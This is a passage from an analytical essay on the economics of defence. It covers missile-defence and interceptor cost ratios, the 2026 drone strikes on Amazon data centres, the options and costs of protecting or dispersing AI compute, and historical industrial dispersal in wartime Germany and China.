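If the cost grows in proportion to the number of simultaneous targets, and an extra missile costs the attacker $100 million, R is a little over 0.001. An attacker gets that ratio by firing everything at the same time from the same region. If it fires a second group half an hour later, other satellites will have moved into range. Putting more warheads on each missile doesn't make R worse, but even with ten warheads per missile, the defender would pay over $7 billion to stop each warhead.

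Cheaper launches would barely change this. According to C4ISRNET (2025), older studies assumed a launch cost of about $10,000 per pound and put the cost of 1,300 to 2,000 interceptors at $264 billion to $831 billion. CBO's new estimate assumes $500 per kilogram, less than a fortieth as much, and launches make up under 5 per cent of the total. Most of the money goes on building and replacing satellites.

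### What Golden Dome is for

CBO's design assumes an attack by a regional adversary, such as North Korea. CBO wrote that the design could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack, and that either country could overwhelm it with its existing missiles. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's total cost estimate falls to $448 billion without the space interceptors.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years and rejects the comparison with CBO's estimate. He said CBO "is not estimating what I'm building", as quoted in Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. CBO agrees that it priced an illustrative system, because the Pentagon hasn't published its plans. The Pentagon also refused CBO's requests for briefings, according to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation,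 Rogue Attacks* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the difference between the two estimates comes from a smaller system and how much from costs in other budgets.

In September 2026 Guetlein gave the programme a narrower first goal, which is to connect existing systems by 2028 to defend against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on the country's leaders. Newer technology would follow by 2035. He has told Congress that he won't produce the space interceptors if they prove unaffordable. Senate appropriators have since cut the programme's 2027 funding from the $17.5 billion requested to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*.

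The first goal suits the ratios better than Trump's original order did. The United States has 44 interceptors for use against intercontinental missiles, enough to engage 22 warheads at two interceptors each or 11 at four each. That could matter against North Korea but would make little difference against Russia. The United States can afford a poor ratio against North Korea, whose annual output is, by most estimates, less than the average of $60 billion a year that CBO's full system would cost. But if the space layer can engage only ten missiles, North Korea could get one past it by building an eleventh, which any surface interceptors would then have to stop.

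### Interceptions in the 2026 war with Iran

In 2026 Iran retaliated against its neighbours with a large mixed attack of missiles and drones, which tested modern defences. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had detected 186 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and 812 drones by 3 March, four days into the war. The UAE defence ministry said it had shot down 172 of the ballistic missiles. *UAE intercepts 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones amid Iranian attacks*, in The Global Filipino Magazine, reports that another 13 fell into the sea and one landed in the country. Of the drones, 57 landed, a leakage rate of 7 per cent.

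By a later count in Defence Leaders, 81 of 1,440 drones had got through. Under 4 per cent of the 628 that arrived between the two counts therefore got through. All these figures come from the UAE government, which had an interest in reassuring residents and investors, but they suggest that the cheaper weapon was more likely to get through.

The attacks also slowed. In the first four days, the UAE shot down about 190 drones and 43 ballistic missiles a day. Over the next month, it shot down about 40 drones and 10 ballistic missiles a day, judging by the totals Virgin Radio Dubai gave in early April. As in the 2025 war, the slowdown alone doesn't show how many launchers Iran had lost.

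American forces used some of their most expensive interceptors. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated how many they fired in the 39 days before the ceasefire. Fox News reports the CSIS estimates as 190 to 290 THAAD interceptors, at about $15.5 million each, and 130 to 250 SM-3s, at about $28.7 million each. Small Wars Journal gives a figure of 1,060 to 1,430 for the newest Patriot interceptor, which costs $3.9 million. Together these would have cost $11 billion to $17 billion.

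### Comparing an interceptor's price with a drone's

Most public estimates put the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000. Commentators often note that a Patriot interceptor costs about 100 times as much and conclude that the defender is losing. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein told senators that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper threats can't work over the long term.

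Like the objection to Schelling's nylon vest, this comparison leaves out the damage that the defender avoids. Suppose a drone heading for a fuel depot would cause $20 million of damage. An interceptor that costs $3.9 million and has an 80 per cent chance of stopping the drone prevents $16 million of damage on average, so the defender should fire. If the drone is heading for empty desert, the defender should let it land, as the UAE seems to have done with some of the missiles that fell into the sea.

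That settles whether to fire an interceptor the defender already owns, but it doesn't make Patriots a sensible way to stop drones year after year. An attacker can buy 1,000 drones at $35,000 each for $35 million, and stopping them with one Patriot apiece would cost $3.9 billion. The defender might prevent more than $3.9 billion in damage each time and still run out of money before the attacker does.

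The defender is likely to run out of interceptors before it runs out of money. Air Force Times reports that Lockheed Martin delivered just over 600 of the newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, fewer than two a day. American forces fired between 27 and 37 a day during the war. Replacing them at the 2025 rate would take about two years if every interceptor went to the United States, and CSIS estimates that a new order would take about three and a half years to arrive. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), CSIS estimated that by late July the United States had between 759 and 827 Patriot interceptors left, roughly a third of its pre-war stock.

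When interceptors are this scarce, their price is a poor guide to the cost of firing one. Suppose a country has 100 Patriots left and expects 100 more ballistic missiles, each of which would do $50 million of damage. Firing a Patriot at the drone heading for the fuel depot would prevent $16 million of damage on average, but saving it for a ballistic missile would prevent an average of $40 million. The country should let the drone hit the depot, even though the interceptor cost only $3.9 million and the government could easily afford another.

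The same scarcity can leave a defender exposed in its next war, even if the current one goes well. In April CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions to continue fighting Iran "under any plausible scenario" but might not be fully prepared for another conflict soon afterwards, Responsible Statecraft reports. Outsiders don't know the exact size of the stocks. CSIS put the pre-war number of THAAD interceptors at 360 in April and 452 in July.

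It is fairer to compare a Patriot with a ballistic missile, since CSIS sees no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. If an Iranian missile costs $1 million and the defender fires two Patriots at it, R is 0.13. Suppose the UAE had stopped its first 172 missiles this way, and each would otherwise have done $30 million of damage. It would have spent $1.3 billion to prevent about $5.2 billion of damage, so the defence would have been well worth its cost despite the poor ratio. It would also have used 344 Patriots in four days, or nearly seven months of production.

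### Ukraine's interceptor drones

Ukraine faces the same drones in larger numbers and has never had enough Patriots to use on them. During 2025 it began using small interceptor drones, which crews steer into attacking drones or detonate beside them. Manufacturers and officials usually quote $2,000 to $5,000 each and claim thousands of interceptions, though no one has published an independent count of the misses.

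If an interceptor costs $3,000 and hits half the time, stopping a drone takes two interceptors on average, which cost $6,000. Against a $35,000 drone, R is nearly 6. Even if the interceptor hit only one time in ten, R would be slightly above 1. Workshops can also make these interceptors much faster than Lockheed Martin can make Patriots, so the stock is less likely to run out.

The price per interception leaves out radars and crews. Small interceptors also have a short range, so Ukraine has to spread them across the routes that drones might take. If Russia can send all its drones down any one of ten routes, and Ukraine has to keep enough interceptors on each, R falls from nearly 6 to about 0.6. Ukraine can avoid some of this duplication because a propeller-driven Shahed flies at less than 200 km/h and takes hours to cross the country, so crews further along the route get another chance to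 shoot it down, and some can move to meet it. Russia has responded with jet-powered drones, which cost more but give each crew less time. None of these interceptors can catch a ballistic missile, so Ukraine still depends on Patriots, which the United States and the Gulf states also want.

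## AI data centres: what they cost to hit and to protect

An AI data centre is one or more buildings full of specialised chips that train and run AI systems. The chips' processing capacity is called compute. The owner can't move a large data centre out of the way of an attack, but can strengthen, bury or defend it, split it into smaller sites, or try to hide it. Until 2026, analysts had no good example of an attack to test these options against.

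### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones hit two in the UAE directly, and another came down near the third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute, an industry reliability adviser, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because AWS runs American military work there. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that outsiders don't know whether any military computing was affected.

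The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and firefighting added water damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services were disrupted. Payment firms, a ride-hailing company and several of the UAE's largest banks had problems.

AWS's recovery forecasts steadily worsened. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that in the first days AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery. On 30 April AWS said the UAE sites would need several more months to recover, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) found 37 services still listed as disrupted. Also in April, AWS lost a second group of facilities in Bahrain, which took all its operations there offline. On 15 September it admitted that it could not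 recover some customers' data, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). In late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that AWS had still not restored service in Bahrain or in parts of the UAE. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

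Nobody has published the number of drones Iran aimed at these sites, but a rough estimate of their cost is possible. If 7 per cent got through, the rate across the UAE in the first days of the war, two hits would take about 29 drones. At $35,000 each, they would cost about $1 million, or $500,000 per facility. If replacing each facility cost $500 million, the cost-exchange ratio, R, would be 0.001. The real ratio could easily be several times higher or lower, but not close to 1.

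### Why spare capacity nearby was not enough

AWS plans for the loss of buildings. It groups its data centres into 39 regions around the world, each with at least three "availability zones". A zone is one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network connections. All the zones in a region are within 100 kilometres of one another, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Data therefore passes between them almost instantly, and if one zone fails, the others take over its work.

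This takes spare capacity. With three zones, each can normally run at two-thirds of its limit, so that any two can carry the full load. If two zones fail, the last one can carry only half of it. In general,

capacity to buy = capacity needed × zones / (zones − zones lost)

A company with three zones has to buy 1.5 times the capacity it needs if it wants to survive losing one zone, and three times if it wants to survive losing two. With twelve zones, it can survive losing two by buying only 1.2 times the capacity it needs. Adding small zones is therefore a much cheaper way to prepare for several losses than keeping idle machines in a few large ones.

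AWS's arrangement works well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once. If each zone has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in a given year, the chance that at least two of the three fail that year is about 0.03 per cent, and the chance that they fail at the same time is even smaller. The calculation doesn't apply in a war, because the same enemy can attack every zone. Iran knocked out two of the UAE's three zones on the first day. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

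Separating sites by 100 kilometres protects against a fire, a flood or a local power cut, but customers who kept copies in another part of the world were much better off during the strikes. After the March strikes, AWS advised everyone in Bahrain to move their work elsewhere, and most had done so by the time the second zone failed in April. The customers who permanently lost data had stored it only in Bahrain, or only in one zone of the UAE.

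A trained AI system consists of model weights, which are numbers stored in files that can be copied. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, takes up about 0.7 terabytes at one byte per weight and fits on a portable drive. A company can keep copies of its weights on several continents for almost nothing, but it can't duplicate the chips that run them so cheaply.

### How much compute sits in one place

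In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that they might attack a much larger target, Stargate UAE, a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The video included a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, but two people familiar with the project confirmed that the map was right, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*.

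Stargate UAE will use one gigawatt of power and cost about $30 billion. It is the first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, which would cover 26 square kilometres. At the same price per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost about $150 billion.

Data centres have grown quickly. When the research organisation Epoch AI published *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ran on 350 megawatts and OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Texas, ran on 240. By September 2026, Epoch AI's ranking of operating sites put Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. All the AI chips Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 needed a little over ten gigawatts, so a site the size of Colossus 2 could have powered nearly a tenth of them. Its share of today's total is smaller because companies have added so much capacity since. The developer of a site in Wyoming says the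 site could eventually expand to ten gigawatts.

Epoch AI estimates that a ten-gigawatt cluster would need about 51,000 server racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's chips. At roughly $3 million a rack, these would cost about $150 billion. The buildings, with their power and cooling, would add about $90 billion, for a total of $240 billion, or $24 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates are higher. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion. Newer chips cost more but also do more work per watt, so the amount of compute in a gigawatt depends on the chips used.

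Protecting a data centre with better walls or a tunnel raises the cost of the building but not of the computers. Duplicating the site means paying for the computers again.

### Strengthening and defending a site where it stands

Security at most data centres, such as fences, guards and cameras, is meant to keep people out. Since the strikes, Gulf companies have been considering defences against air attack. Security analysts told EnterpriseAM that nets and electronic jamming are among the cheaper options, while interceptor systems and underground construction are among the most expensive. The UAE is also considering blast-resistant concrete and backup power and cooling, according to Reuters. Owners can also keep spare parts to shorten repairs.

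No one has published prices for these measures at a large data centre, but a $500 million programme would add only about 2 per cent to the cost of a $24 billion site. The protection produces no extra compute, however, and a competitor out of Iran's range doesn't have to buy it. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that the expense makes the economics of building in the Gulf "look much more challenging". Before the war, he was already criticising American companies for building AI data centres there.

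So far, investors haven't left the Gulf. Work on more than $100 billion of projects there has continued without broad stoppages, although insurance costs have risen sharply and some boards have become more cautious. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in the region by 2030. The firms may think another attack is unlikely, or expect governments to pay for the defences.

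### What burial would cost

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate in *Superintelligence Strategy* that building data centres underground would take three to five times longer than building on the surface and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Whether that is a high price depends on the size of the data centre. At Epoch AI's prices, ten gigawatts of data centre capacity on the surface costs $240 billion. If burial tripled the price of the buildings and left the computers unchanged, the total would be $420 billion, which fits the estimate, and most of that would go on things the owner would buy anyway. On the same assumption, one gigawatt would cost $42 billion. For one gigawatt to cost $300 billion, its buildings would have to cost more than 30 times as much as on the surface. The estimate is therefore plausible for the very largest clusters, but not for a site like Stargate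 UAE.

The cost of digging alone doesn't account for even a tripling in price. Suppose one gigawatt needs four million cubic metres of halls and tunnels, about one and a half times the volume of the Great Pyramid, and excavating and lining them costs $500 per cubic metre. That comes to $2 billion, less than a tenth of the price of the site. Cooling is the harder problem, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, which the owner has to get out of the rock. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have put far smaller data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves, but no one has done this at a gigawatt, so the true cost could be well above $2 billion.

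The longer construction time is easier to believe and may matter more. If a surface site takes two years, an underground one would take six to ten. The owner could keep the chips from becoming obsolete in storage by waiting to buy them until the halls were ready, but by then a rival with surface sites would have been using its compute for years. A government could reduce the delay by using existing caverns or burying only part of its capacity. Reuters reports that Emirati officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, including the military's, and underground construction for other parts of the campus. They haven't settled on a plan, and Reuters couldn't determine the cost. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

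Burial gives the best protection against an enemy that has only drones and ordinary missiles. An enemy with very heavy bombs may be able to close a buried site without destroying it, as at Fordow. Most of the $15 billion of computers would survive, but the owner would have to reopen the site before using them.

### Splitting one training run across many sites

The UAE will probably also spread the later phases of its campus across the country, according to four of Reuters' sources. How much compute this dispersal protects depends on what the chips are being used for.

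Training is difficult to disperse. It adjusts a model's weights in a long series of small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how the weights should change and combine their results. With the usual method, no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished, so companies put the chips close together and connect them with very fast links.

Epoch AI calculated how a ten-gigawatt training run could be spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. Each site would hold a full copy of the model and process its own share of every batch. A 100-day run would have about 1.8 million steps of roughly five seconds each. Light needs only 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the network. If each link had 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable, exchanging the results for a model with 72 trillion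 weights would take about 0.22 seconds in all, so the run would take at most 5 per cent longer than on a single site.

The network would cost about $410 million ($290 million for fibre and $120 million for switches), less than half a per cent of the $90 billion for buildings. Epoch AI's estimate comes from a model rather than a real run of this size, and it leaves out permits and the cost of hiring skilled staff in 23 places. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough power.

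Epoch AI's design for training across 23 sites is meant to get around electricity shortages, not to survive an attack. Every site has to send its results before the next step begins, so losing one stops the other 22 until engineers rearrange the system. An attacker could therefore interrupt training by hitting any one of the 23 sites.

Google researchers have been working on a method that avoids this. With their earlier technique, DiLoCo, each site trains on its own for many steps and then shares a summary of how its model weights have changed, which greatly reduces traffic between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version that also stops making sites wait for one another. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, as long as there are enough of them, and counts updates more heavily if they come from sites that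 have processed more data. A site that drops out can rejoin later and copy the current model weights. In a simulation with eight data centres, the newer version needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth between sites, compared with 198 for the usual method.

The Google team simulated this with chips that each failed about once a year. A "learner" here is a group of chips that trains independently. The table gives the share of the cluster's time spent on useful work.

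| Independent learners | 150,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 40% |
| 2 | 94% | 54% |
| 4 | 96% | 73% |
| 8 | 98% | 80% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |

A cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. Each failure interrupts the whole cluster if it runs as a single learner, but only a sixteenth of it if the chips are divided among 16 learners.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports a test on real hardware. The team trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centres can provide. Models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4 per cent with the usual method. The loss is very small, but it might grow with size, and a model with 12 billion weights is less than a fiftieth the size of DeepSeek V3.

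The simulated failures were also much milder than an air strike, since a faulty chip is soon working again but a bombed site may be out of service for a year. If each of 16 equal learners had its own site, destroying one would permanently remove about 6 per cent of the compute, and the rest could continue. The simulation doesn't show how losing half the sites to attacks over a few weeks would affect the model's quality, though the run would certainly take longer.

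Companies already split some AI training between buildings or sites for commercial reasons. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a model with 340 billion weights on two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Nvidia presents its software for such runs as a way to overcome limits on power, cooling and space at a single site. Microsoft plans to connect its largest AI data centres into one network for the same purpose. If these efforts succeed, companies will already have paid much of the cost of splitting by the time anyone considers an attack.

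The pieces cannot be arbitrarily small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over home internet connections would take 5,000 years with the usual method. Small companies have used methods that share less data to train models with billions of weights over the internet, but those models are far behind the largest ones.

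### Running a finished model

Running a model for users is much easier to spread out, because each copy answers its own questions and doesn't have to exchange anything with the others. One rack in Epoch AI's example has enough memory for a model the size of DeepSeek V3, and one gigawatt supplies about 5,100 of these racks. In principle, the owner could put each rack in a different town.

If an attack destroys a tenth of the racks, the service loses a tenth of its capacity. It keeps running, though users elsewhere may wait a little longer for an answer. The owner can cheaply prevent even that delay by spreading spare capacity over many sites. By the formula for spare capacity, 100 equal sites need 11 per cent more capacity to survive the loss of ten, while three equal sites need 50 per cent more to survive the loss of one.

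The distinction between training a model and running it is also becoming less clear. Developers now use much of their training compute to have a model generate practice data or attempt tasks, and then adjust the weights according to the results. Epoch AI points out that this work is easier to divide than ordinary training, because the attempts are mostly independent. As this work takes up more of training, more of training can survive the loss of a site. But a new method that needed more communication between chips would push companies back towards single campuses.

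### Hiding compute on land, under the sea and in orbit

Carter's planners planned to hide each MX missile among 22 decoys because an empty shelter was cheap compared with a missile. A convincing decoy data centre would be expensive. At Epoch AI's prices, the building with its power and cooling costs $9 billion per gigawatt, more than a third of the price of a working site, and if it used no electricity, an attacker could tell that it was a decoy. The owner might do better to buy computers for the building and make it a second working site.

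Small sites are easier to hide. A one-megawatt room with about five racks could fit in an ordinary warehouse and use no more electricity than a factory. But hiding a gigawatt this way takes 1,000 warehouses, and thousands of employees, suppliers and electricity companies would know about them.

Data centres can be put under the sea, but this currently does little to hide them. In 2018 Microsoft sank a container with 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and raised it two years later. It reported that the servers had failed an eighth as often as those on land, probably because the container held dry nitrogen and no people. The container used about a quarter of a megawatt, so a gigawatt would take about 4,000 of them. Chinese state media put the capacity of a larger project off Shanghai at 24 megawatts and its cost at 1.6 billion yuan, about $225 million, or $9 million per megawatt. That is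 close to the price of a building on land, although the two figures may not cover the same things.

Both projects were public. A data centre on the seabed is harder to hide than a submarine because it doesn't move, needs a cable to shore, and has to be lowered into place by ships that satellites can see. If a government did install one secretly, the water would make it harder to reach with drones and ordinary missiles. But the government would have to keep the location secret for years, as with the MX shelters, and an enemy that discovered it could choose when to attack.

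Putting compute on lorries works only at small scale. A lorry carrying five racks needs about a megawatt. A diesel generator of that size burns around 6,000 litres of fuel a day, so a gigawatt would take 1,000 lorries and about 200 tanker loads a day. Anyone searching for the lorries could follow the tankers. A few dozen lorries connected to the electricity grid would be much harder to find and could run many copies of a finished model.

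A data centre in orbit could run on sunlight, but everything in it would have to be light enough to launch. If each kilowatt of compute needs 20 kilograms of chips, solar panels and radiators, one gigawatt would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching that would cost $10 billion at the $500 per kilogram that the Congressional Budget Office assumed for Golden Dome, which is less than the computers would cost. Launches today cost several times as much. Cheap drones can't reach satellites, and the owner could spread the chips over thousands of them. But satellites are hard to repair, and they follow predictable paths that governments and amateurs can track. Google plans to launch two prototypes in 2027 to test how well its chips work in space, so orbital compute on this scale is still a long way off.

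### One gigawatt in three forms

A worked example shows how these choices affect R. All the numbers about attacks are assumptions chosen to be simple and don't describe any real site.

A defender who wants one gigawatt of compute can build a single surface site for $24 billion. Twenty surface sites of 50 megawatts each cost $25 billion, because the network and duplicated staff and equipment add $1 billion. An underground site costs $42 billion, with buildings that cost three times as much as those on the surface.

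The attacker can buy drones at $35,000 each, one in ten of which gets through, or missiles at $5 million each, half of which get through. The example counts a site as destroyed if it is out of action for a year. That takes ten drone hits or two missile hits for a surface site of any size, and 50 missile hits for the underground site, which drones can't harm.

| One gigawatt as | Cost to add | Cost to destroy with drones | R | Cost to destroy with missiles | R |
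|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One surface site | $24 billion | $3.5 million | 0.00015 | $20 million | 0.0008 |
| Twenty surface sites | $25 billion | $70 million | 0.003 | $400 million | 0.016 |
| One underground site | $42 billion | Not possible | – | $500 million | 0.012 |

Data centres are so expensive that all the ratios are far below 1, and a defender can't win by building more of them than the attacker can hit. If the gigawatt of capacity will be built anyway, only the cost of protecting it counts. On that basis, R for splitting is 0.07 against drones and 0.4 against missiles, and R for burial is about 0.03 against missiles. If burial added only the $2 billion for digging, its R would be 0.25.

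Splitting does better than burial here mainly because it costs so little. It also limits the damage from a small attack. An attacker with 20 missiles gets ten hits, which is more than enough to close the single surface site. The same ten hits would close only five of the twenty small sites, leaving 75 per cent of the compute. The underground site would stay open unless the damage built up over several attacks. Against an enemy with drones but no suitable missiles, burial is the only one of the three that guarantees survival, and its R has no upper limit.

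Splitting and active defence also work well together. Suppose nets, jammers and small interceptors cut the share of drones getting through from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and cost $100 million for the large site or $20 million for each small one. At the large site, the attacker's cost rises from $3.5 million to $35 million, or about 30 cents for each dollar spent on defence. At the twenty small sites, the defences cost $400 million and raise the attacker's cost from $70 million to $700 million, or about $1.60 for each dollar spent on defence. Splitting loses this advantage if each small site needs defences as expensive as the large site's. That is likely with Patriots, because their radars and launchers cost about the same whatever they are guarding.

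The number of weapons may matter more than their price. Destroying the single undefended site takes 100 drones, while destroying the twenty defended ones takes 20,000, about 14 times the 1,440 in the UAE's later tally. With missiles, the attacker would need only 80 to score the required 40 hits, if half got through. But the UAE reported that only one of the first 186 ballistic missiles fired at it landed on its territory. At that rate, 40 hits would take more than 7,000 missiles, provided the defender didn't run out of interceptors.

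Counting a year's closure as destruction also overstates the defender's loss if the computers survive, because the owner loses only a year's use of the site. If computers last five years and buildings last twenty, a year's use of a $24 billion site is worth about $3.5 billion, plus any losses from being delayed in a race with a rival. The attacker would have to pay for another attack to close the site for a second year.

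The figures for twenty sites apply only if each site can work without the others, as it can when running a finished model. If the sites are training a new model with the usual method, closing any one of them interrupts the run, so the attacker's cost falls from $70 million to $3.5 million, the cost of closing one site. Engineers might need only hours or days to reconfigure the network and resume training, but the attacker can then close another site. A company that splits its training across sites to survive an attack therefore has to use a method like Google's, and no one has yet shown that such a method works for the largest models.

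## Industry: what dispersal costs and how fast losses are replaced

A company that loses a data centre can buy more chips if manufacturers are still producing them. In a long war, how quickly the defender replaces its losses may matter more than how many assets survive the first attack. The attacker can then attack the factories, and a government that fears this can disperse them or put them underground. Dispersing factories usually lowers their output, even if they are never attacked.

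### Lost buildings and lost output

Destroying a factory removes little output if other factories can produce more. Suppose ten equal factories each run one shift a day. If bombs destroy five of them, the other five can make up the whole loss by running two shifts, provided they can find the workers and materials. If a sixth is destroyed, the remaining four running two shifts would produce a fifth less than the original ten. A three-month stock of finished parts also covers the loss of a factory that reopens within three months.

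The owner can usually repair the damage too, so the attacker may have to hit the same factory again and again. The result depends on how long repairs take and how soon the next hit comes:

share of time working = time between reopening and the next hit / (that time + repair time)

A factory that needs two months of repairs after each hit, and then runs for ten months before the next one, works 83 per cent of the time. To keep it closed more than half the time, the attacker has to hit it again within two months of each reopening. If each successful attack costs $1 million, a full year of lost production costs the attacker $6 million.

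### German aircraft production under bombing

In 1943 the Allied air forces made German aircraft factories a main target to gain control of the air before invading France the following spring. The American government then set up a large organisation to find out what the bombing had achieved. Paul Nitze, who later proposed the cost test for Reagan's missile defences, was one of its directors.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) says that Germany had expected a short war and that much of its industry still ran on one shift, with more machines than it used. Production in bombed cities usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because most factories stood on the outskirts and escaped serious damage.

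Before the Allied bombing offensive, the German aircraft industry had at least twice the plant and equipment it needed, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947). As bombs hit the main plants, managers moved the work to smaller, concealed factories. Germany reported making 53,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944. The investigators estimated that it would have made about 18,000 more without the bombing, a loss of about a quarter of its potential output. They attributed roughly half the loss to the destruction of factories and the other half to dispersal and the inefficiency it caused.

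Dispersal reduced Germany's aircraft output by about 9,000, or 13 per cent of its potential. Moving machinery interrupted production, and scattered factories needed more managers and transport. But the investigators thought Germany would probably have lost at least as much output if it had left its factories where they were.

These figures depend on an estimate of what Germany would have produced without the bombing, which nobody can check. Production rose sharply in the spring of 1944, just after the heaviest attacks, because of expansion plans that Germany had made six to nine months earlier. The rise was smaller by weight than by number of aircraft, but it still surprised the Allies, who had lost track of many factories after the dispersal. They estimated that Germany would make 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but German records show deliveries of 39,807.

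The blog post *Allied Bombing and German Aircraft* (2015) questions those records. The American investigators couldn't account for 17,000 German aircraft, and the post suggests that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his deputy Karl-Otto Saur inflated the figures to please Hitler. If all 17,000 were invented and counted in 1944 production, the true total for that year was about 23,000, very close to the Allied estimate. But the missing aircraft may have been real. Germany was short of fuel and pilots by then, and its forces could have abandoned or wrecked thousands of aircraft in the chaos of defeat without recording it.

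The historian Adam Tooze argues in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) that the bombing achieved more than the American investigators thought. They concluded that raids on cities before the autumn of 1944 had little effect on total war production, but Tooze argues that British raids on the Ruhr, the main coal and steel region, stopped the growth of arms production in 1943. Output figures can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show how much would have been produced without the raids.

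German factories also recovered quickly because heavy machines survived better than the buildings around them. Workers often dug machine tools out of the rubble and had them running again fairly soon. Fire did much more damage to motors and electrical controls. A modern chip factory or data centre is full of delicate electrical equipment, so its owner should expect to salvage less. Attackers are also more accurate now. Over the whole war, only about 20 per cent of the bombs American crews aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aim point.

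### How dispersal made Germany depend on its railways

A dispersed industry has to move parts between its factories. If a plant needs parts from 20 workshops and each delivery has an independent 99 per cent chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 20 do is 82 per cent. If the chance for each delivery falls to 90 per cent, the chance for all 20 falls to 12 per cent. A plant that makes most of its own parts and needs only two deliveries would still have an 81 per cent chance of getting both on time. Stocks of parts can make up for late deliveries until they run out.

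Something similar happened in Germany in the autumn of 1944. The scattered factories were still making more and more airframes and engines, and aircraft factories were no longer a primary target. Then bombing disrupted transport and fuel ran short, and deliveries of finished aircraft fell almost to nothing. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded that dispersal had "defeated itself". It could not determine how much each kind of attack had contributed, because the Allies were bombing factories, railways and fuel plants at the same time.

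German leaders eventually decided to bring production back together underground, where bombs couldn't reach it. In 1942 and early 1943, Allied bombs had failed to penetrate the 12-foot concrete roofs that protected submarines in port. But the underground factories came too late to affect the outcome and used up millions of hours of labour, much of it forced. At the Nordhausen complex, the SS made concentration-camp prisoners dig tunnels and build rockets, and about 20,000 prisoners died in the camps that served it.

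### China's Third Front

China started dispersing its industry much earlier. In 1964 its leaders feared war with the United States or the Soviet Union and began building a second industrial base, the Third Front, deep in the interior. They told planners to put factories near mountains, spread them out and conceal them, in caves if necessary. About 15 million workers took part.

China spent about 40 per cent of its national construction budget on the Third Front programme between 1964 and 1980, according to *Proletarian China*. The encyclopedia article *Third Front (China)* puts the cost at 205 billion yuan, or 39 per cent of national investment in basic industry and infrastructure. The first wave included a steel town at Panzhihua, a weapons complex in the mountains around Chongqing and three railways connecting the south-western provincial capitals. The Cultural Revolution disrupted the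 work in late 1966, and a second wave began in 1969.

Many factories were far from suppliers and customers. Engineers also designed, built and started up plants at the same time, which led to defects. If, for example, each yuan invested in the mountains produced a third less than it would have on the coast, putting 39 per cent of investment there would reduce the total output of China's new factories by 13 per cent. China would lose that output every year, in addition to the money spent on the railways.

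No one attacked, so the protection was never tested. Whether it was worthwhile depends on how likely war looked and how much more valuable a factory's output would be during a war. Suppose dispersal reduces output by 10 per cent, and war comes after 16 years of peace. By then the dispersed industry has lost 1.6 years' worth of output. In the war, an attack closes half of a concentrated industry for two years but only a tenth of a dispersed one. Over those two years, the concentrated industry makes one year's worth of output and the dispersed one makes 1.62. For dispersal to be worthwhile, wartime output has to be worth about 2.6 times as much as peacetime output, even if war is certain. If there is only an even chance of war, wartime output has to be worth more than five times as much.

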